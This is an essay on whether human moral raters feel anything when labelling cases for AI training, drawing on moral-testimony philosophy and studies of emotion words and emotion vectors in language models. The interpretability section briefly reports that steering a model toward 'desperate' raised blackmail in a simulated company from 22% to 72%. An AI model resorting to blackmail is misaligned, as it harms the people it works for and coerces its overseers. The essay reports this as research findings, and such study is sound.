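The danger with a prejudiced juror is that she feels the wrong thing about the defendant. Other people may judge a case and feel nothing. Suppose Anna is paid to rate short moral cases for a company that builds AI systems. Case 300 is about a landlord who opens his tenants' post. She ticks "wrong" without feeling indignant, and a minute later she has forgotten him.

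### What raters do and what they feel

*MM-SCALE* (2026) paid online workers in the United States and Britain about $12 an hour to rate, from 1 to 5, how acceptable various actions were in a pictured scene. Kumar and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, gave each rater seven or thirty dilemmas and asked how relevant certain moral principles were to each decision. *MoralCLIP* (2025) told its raters to answer quickly from their immediate impressions, because the theory behind the project assumes that moral judgments are often automatic and emotional. But a quick answer can also come from habit or a guess, so this instruction doesn't ensure that raters feel anything.

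There seems to be no direct evidence of how much raters feel while they do this work. The closest evidence comes from studies of repetition. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments with 3,301 people, who judged a misdeed less severely after reading the same description of it several times. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Raunak Pillai and his colleagues found a similar result when they texted headlines about corporate misconduct to 607 American adults over 15 days. Vanderbilt University (2023) reports that the less anger these adults felt, the less unethical they judged the act. But participants in both studies saw the same misdeeds again, while Anna mostly sees new ones, so we can't conclude that her 300th case moves her less than her first.

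Researchers could find out whether a verdict comes with feeling by asking raters how wrong an act is and, separately, how they feel about it. Itkes, Kimchi and colleagues (2017), in *Dissociating Affective and Semantic Valence*, similarly distinguish feeling bad about something from knowing that it is bad. They showed 50 people emotional pictures repeatedly while recording their heart rate and facial muscle activity. Half rated their own feelings, and half rated the pictures. According to *Does the Brief Implicit Association Test Measure Semantic or Affective Valence Representations?*, repetition typically dulls the feeling but not the knowledge.

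### What an unfelt verdict is

The main theories describe Anna's verdict on the landlord differently.

| Position | What her verdict is | How it compares with an indignant verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Prinz | A report of her stored sentiment against such intrusions | It can reveal her values just as well |
| Neo-sentimentalism | A belief that resentment would fit what the landlord did | It can be just as well justified |
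| Kauppinen | An intuitive attraction, or an inference from other beliefs | An attraction is weaker evidence, and an inference is only as good as its premises |
| Rationalism | Possibly a full intuition | It can be as good, or better if indignation would have biased her |

She may instead have guessed, or chosen the answer she thought the company wanted. On Prinz's theory, she reports a sentiment only if she is disposed to feel anger and guilt about opening other people's post. If she ticked "wrong" just because it is illegal, she has reported the law rather than her values.

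### Learning that something is wrong from someone else

A model trained on Anna's verdicts learns about wrongness from what other people say, as a person does when she relies on moral testimony. Fletcher (2016), in *Moral Testimony*, imagines that you have tickets to a boxing match. On the way you meet a friend, who tells you the stadium is on 21st Street, and you believe her. She then tells you that watching boxing is wrong. You believe that too, and go back to your hotel. It seems odd to rely on her for the moral verdict, though it isn't odd to rely on her for the address.

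Accepting a friend's moral verdict seems odd only when you rely on nothing else. Suppose you both think that eating fish is wrong if fish feel pain, and she knows far more than you do about fish. When she tells you that eating fish is wrong, you can infer that they feel pain and draw the moral conclusion yourself.

The most common explanation of the oddness, which Philip Nickel and Alison Hills defend, is that you don't understand why watching boxing is wrong, so you can't stay away for the right reasons. Fletcher thinks this is only part of the answer. It also sounds odd to say, on Ruth's word, that a painting is beautiful, although no moral credit is involved. But it doesn't sound odd to say, on her word, that the Spanish "soñoliento" means sleepy.

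Fletcher proposes that judgments about wrongness and beauty are closely connected with sentiments, and that sentiments are at least difficult to acquire from someone's word alone. If you hear only that Colin is admirable, you may believe it, and perhaps even know it, but you won't admire him, because you don't know what there is to admire. Similarly, someone who has thought carefully about the death penalty and finds it permissible is unlikely to start blaming the people who carry it out just because a trusted friend says it is wrong.

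If a moral judgment is a sentiment, a person who relies on testimony in this way may not be making one. If it is a belief that resentment would be fitting, she can make the judgment but will probably not feel the resentment. Fletcher's proposal is compatible with both theories.

Danger looks like a counterexample to Fletcher's proposal. Fear fits danger much as resentment fits wrongdoing, yet it doesn't seem odd to believe that a dog is dangerous because Ruth said so. Fletcher could answer that a warning alone often frightens us, whereas hearing only that a stranger did something wrong rarely makes us resent him. Even if this answer works, his proposal explains why moral testimony seems odd but doesn't show that it is a bad source of belief. Some philosophers see nothing wrong with taking moral advice from someone who knows better.

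People can also learn from others that a food is disgusting. If a friend tells Anna that fermented shark is disgusting, she can believe it, refuse the dish and warn others, and she may be right. But the shark won't seem disgusting to her until something about it disgusts her. If she then memorised other people's verdicts on ten thousand foods, she could probably predict from a list of ingredients what most people would find disgusting, even if she had never tasted any of it. She would do worse with a food unlike any she had memorised.

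Anna is in a better position as a rater than someone memorising the list of foods, because reading a description of what the landlord did can make her indignant, whereas reading a recipe doesn't let her taste the dish. She may feel nothing when she gives her verdict, but it is still her own. A model trained on it receives the description together with somebody else's verdict, which is closer to memorising the list.

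### A hundred raters and one unfamiliar case

Raters probably label familiar wrongs in much the same way whether or not they feel anything. Most people have learned not to open other people's post, so a rater will tick "wrong" whether she applies that rule, draws on an old sentiment or feels a flash of indignation. Koenigs's patients with brain damage likewise gave unusual answers only when moral rules conflicted.

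Raters who respond with feeling should therefore differ from those who don't mainly where rules conflict or give no answer, and where a rater's principles permit something that would horrify her. They may also differ when the feeling has nothing to do with the act being judged, and then the rater without the feeling has the advantage.

The following case and its numbers are invented. A company sells a program that imitates a dead husband or wife. When a widow tries to cancel, the program writes to her in her husband's style that he doesn't want to die a second time, and she keeps paying. The terms she signed allowed such messages. One hundred raters, who have never come across anything like this, must judge whether the company acted wrongly.

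Suppose that 90% of the raters who are moved by the widow's situation answer "wrong". The others look for a rule, and most find only that she agreed to the terms, so just 30% of them answer "wrong". If *m* is the share of raters who are moved, the share answering "wrong" is:

0.9*m* + 0.3(1 − *m*) = 0.3 + 0.6*m*

| Moved raters | "Wrong" from moved raters | "Wrong" from unmoved raters | Total | Majority label |
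|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | Acceptable |
| 20 | 18 | 24 | 42 | Acceptable |
| 50 | 45 | 15 | 60 | Wrong |
| 100 | 90 | 0 | 90 | Wrong |

The majority answers "wrong" only if more than a third of the raters are moved. If the company training the model kept only the majority label, tiredness among the raters could change that label from "wrong" to "acceptable". Nobody could tell this from the labels, because 42 answers of "wrong" could also come from 100 unmoved raters who disagree about what the widow agreed to.

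The example assumes that feeling changes verdicts. A rationalist might expect moved and unmoved raters who understand the same facts to answer alike. The two percentages would then be equal, and *m* would make no difference. To test this, researchers could ask a random half of the raters to imagine the case from both the widow's side and the company's, and check that this made them feel more without teaching them new facts. A difference in the labels would not show which were correct. Raters who felt pity might notice a kind of manipulation they have no rule for, or they might forget that the widow consented.

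### Emotion words and the ratings models give

A language model gets moral verdicts from ordinary human writing as well as from raters who judge without feeling. Developers first train the model to predict text in a huge collection of this writing, much of it by people who were angry, ashamed or grateful. The model can therefore pick up the connections people make between emotions and moral verdicts.

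In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) tested whether emotion words change models' moral ratings. They took 4,678 contested situations from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and used GPT-5.1 to write one version of each with a positive emotion and one with a negative one. For example, someone buys a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter, "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in the other. Seven models rated the moral acceptability of each version from 1 to 7.

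A second dataset contained 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in groups of two reasonable and two unreasonable claims. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it is your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. Saim and Jiang counted how often adding an emotion reversed a model's ranking of the reasonable and unreasonable pairs.

| Model | Change with positive emotion | Change with negative emotion | Reversals (positive / negative) |
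|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |

Positive emotions usually raised the acceptability ratings and negative ones usually lowered them, but the effect was much weaker in the most capable models. Some emotions had the opposite effect. Remorse tended to raise the ratings, and relief often lowered them.

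Saim and Jiang also had four people rate 100 of the situations. Their average rating was 3.82 for the original versions, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one. Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't share the models' pattern, but four people are too few to establish this, especially since their ratings differed so much. Negative emotions lowered one person's average by 0.26 and raised another's by 0.85.

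The emotion in these stories belongs to the person who acts, not to the judge, so the study is very different from an experiment in which people judge a theft while smelling something foul. The person's emotion can also be a good reason to change a verdict. Some versions begin with "Out of" and an emotion, which gives the person's motive, and Hutcheson would expect a motive such as compassion to matter. Remorse suggests that the person knows she did wrong. A judge with no feelings could take all this into account. The instructions also asked the models to consider how much the added emotions changed the acceptability of the act, which invited them to change their ratings. The study therefore shows that models respond to emotion words, but not that feelings affect their verdicts.

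*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) fits this interpretation, because emotional details in its experiment worked much like other information about a case. Moral scenarios were given extra details about emotions, relationships or consequences, and each kind shifted the models' preferences. Steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it processes the plain scenario, could produce similar shifts without the extra details. Steering towards the emotional versions had about as much effect as steering towards the versions about consequences (slopes of 0.028 and 0.025).

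### Emotion concepts inside models

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of emotion inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They proceeded as follows:

1. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels a particular emotion, for each of 171 emotions.
2. They recorded the model's internal activity on these stories as long lists of numbers.
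3. For each emotion, they averaged the activity across its stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions.

The result is an "emotion vector", a pattern of activity associated with one emotion. These vectors don't depend only on emotion words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, for instance, the vectors' activity changed as the researchers raised the stated dose from safe to dangerous. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports similar vectors in two other models, arranged from pleasant to unpleasant much as people rate those emotions.

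A model can contain information about an emotion without using it, as *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) points out, so Sofroniew and colleagues also steered the model with the vectors. They had it choose between two activities at a time and scored each activity by how often it won, as chess players are scored. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that strengthening the "desperate" vector and suppressing the "calm" one raised the rate of blackmail in a simulated company from 22% to 72%, while steering the opposite way reduced it to zero.

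Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model represents emotion concepts and that these representations influence its behaviour. They call this "functional emotions" and don't claim that the model feels anything. The same vectors become active whether the emotion belongs to the user, a fictional character or the assistant the model plays. The vectors also follow whichever emotion matters most for the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

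Goldenberg and Gross, who study emotion in people, think even the term "functional emotions" is too generous. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes are part of the fear. They argue that the model's emotion representations influence its output as any other feature of the context does, and that its processing has a fixed structure that emotions don't reorganise. But a model with a fixed structure still draws on different earlier words depending on what it is processing, and an emotion vector might affect which ones it uses. Goldenberg and Gross are right, though, that a change in output is not enough to show that it does.

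Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, asks whether models have states that function like pleasant and unpleasant feelings, conscious or not. Such states should make a model seek more of some things and less of others. Williams finds little evidence of this in the emotion vectors, and notes that adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector made blackmail less common. The states researchers have found could instead be preferences, judgments about value, beliefs about someone else's feelings or part of playing a role. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise says that the best current evidence concerns emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions.

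### Matching human verdicts without having an emotion

Suppose a model processes the investigator's report about Martin and outputs that it was wrong to mock the trainee, and its "angry" vector is active at the time. An indignant person would give the same verdict. But the vector may be active because the trainee would be angry, or because angry words often follow such stories. Its activity therefore doesn't establish that the model is angry, just as a novelist can describe a character's fury without being furious.

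For Kauppinen, the model would have a moral intuition only if it had an emotion that presented the mockery to it as wrong. Neither the verdict nor the vector shows that it does. On Prinz's theory, the model would need to be disposed to feel anger and guilt, not just to produce angry or guilty sentences. Rationalists can't assume that the model has an intuition either, because it could output the right answer without anything seeming true to it. The neo-sentimentalist account of moral judgment requires less, since a model that could have beliefs could perhaps believe that resentment would be fitting.

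A person can still learn from the model's verdict if the model is reliable about cases of that kind. Its agreement with human raters is good evidence of reliability when their verdicts are sound and the new case resembles the ones they judged. It is weaker evidence for a case like the widow's, where the label might depend on how many raters were moved. If Anna hears only the verdict that something is wrong, then like the person with the boxing tickets, she may believe it without feeling anything. If the model's output also includes a description of what happened, and she has reason to think it is accurate, she can respond to the case herself and compare her response with the verdict.
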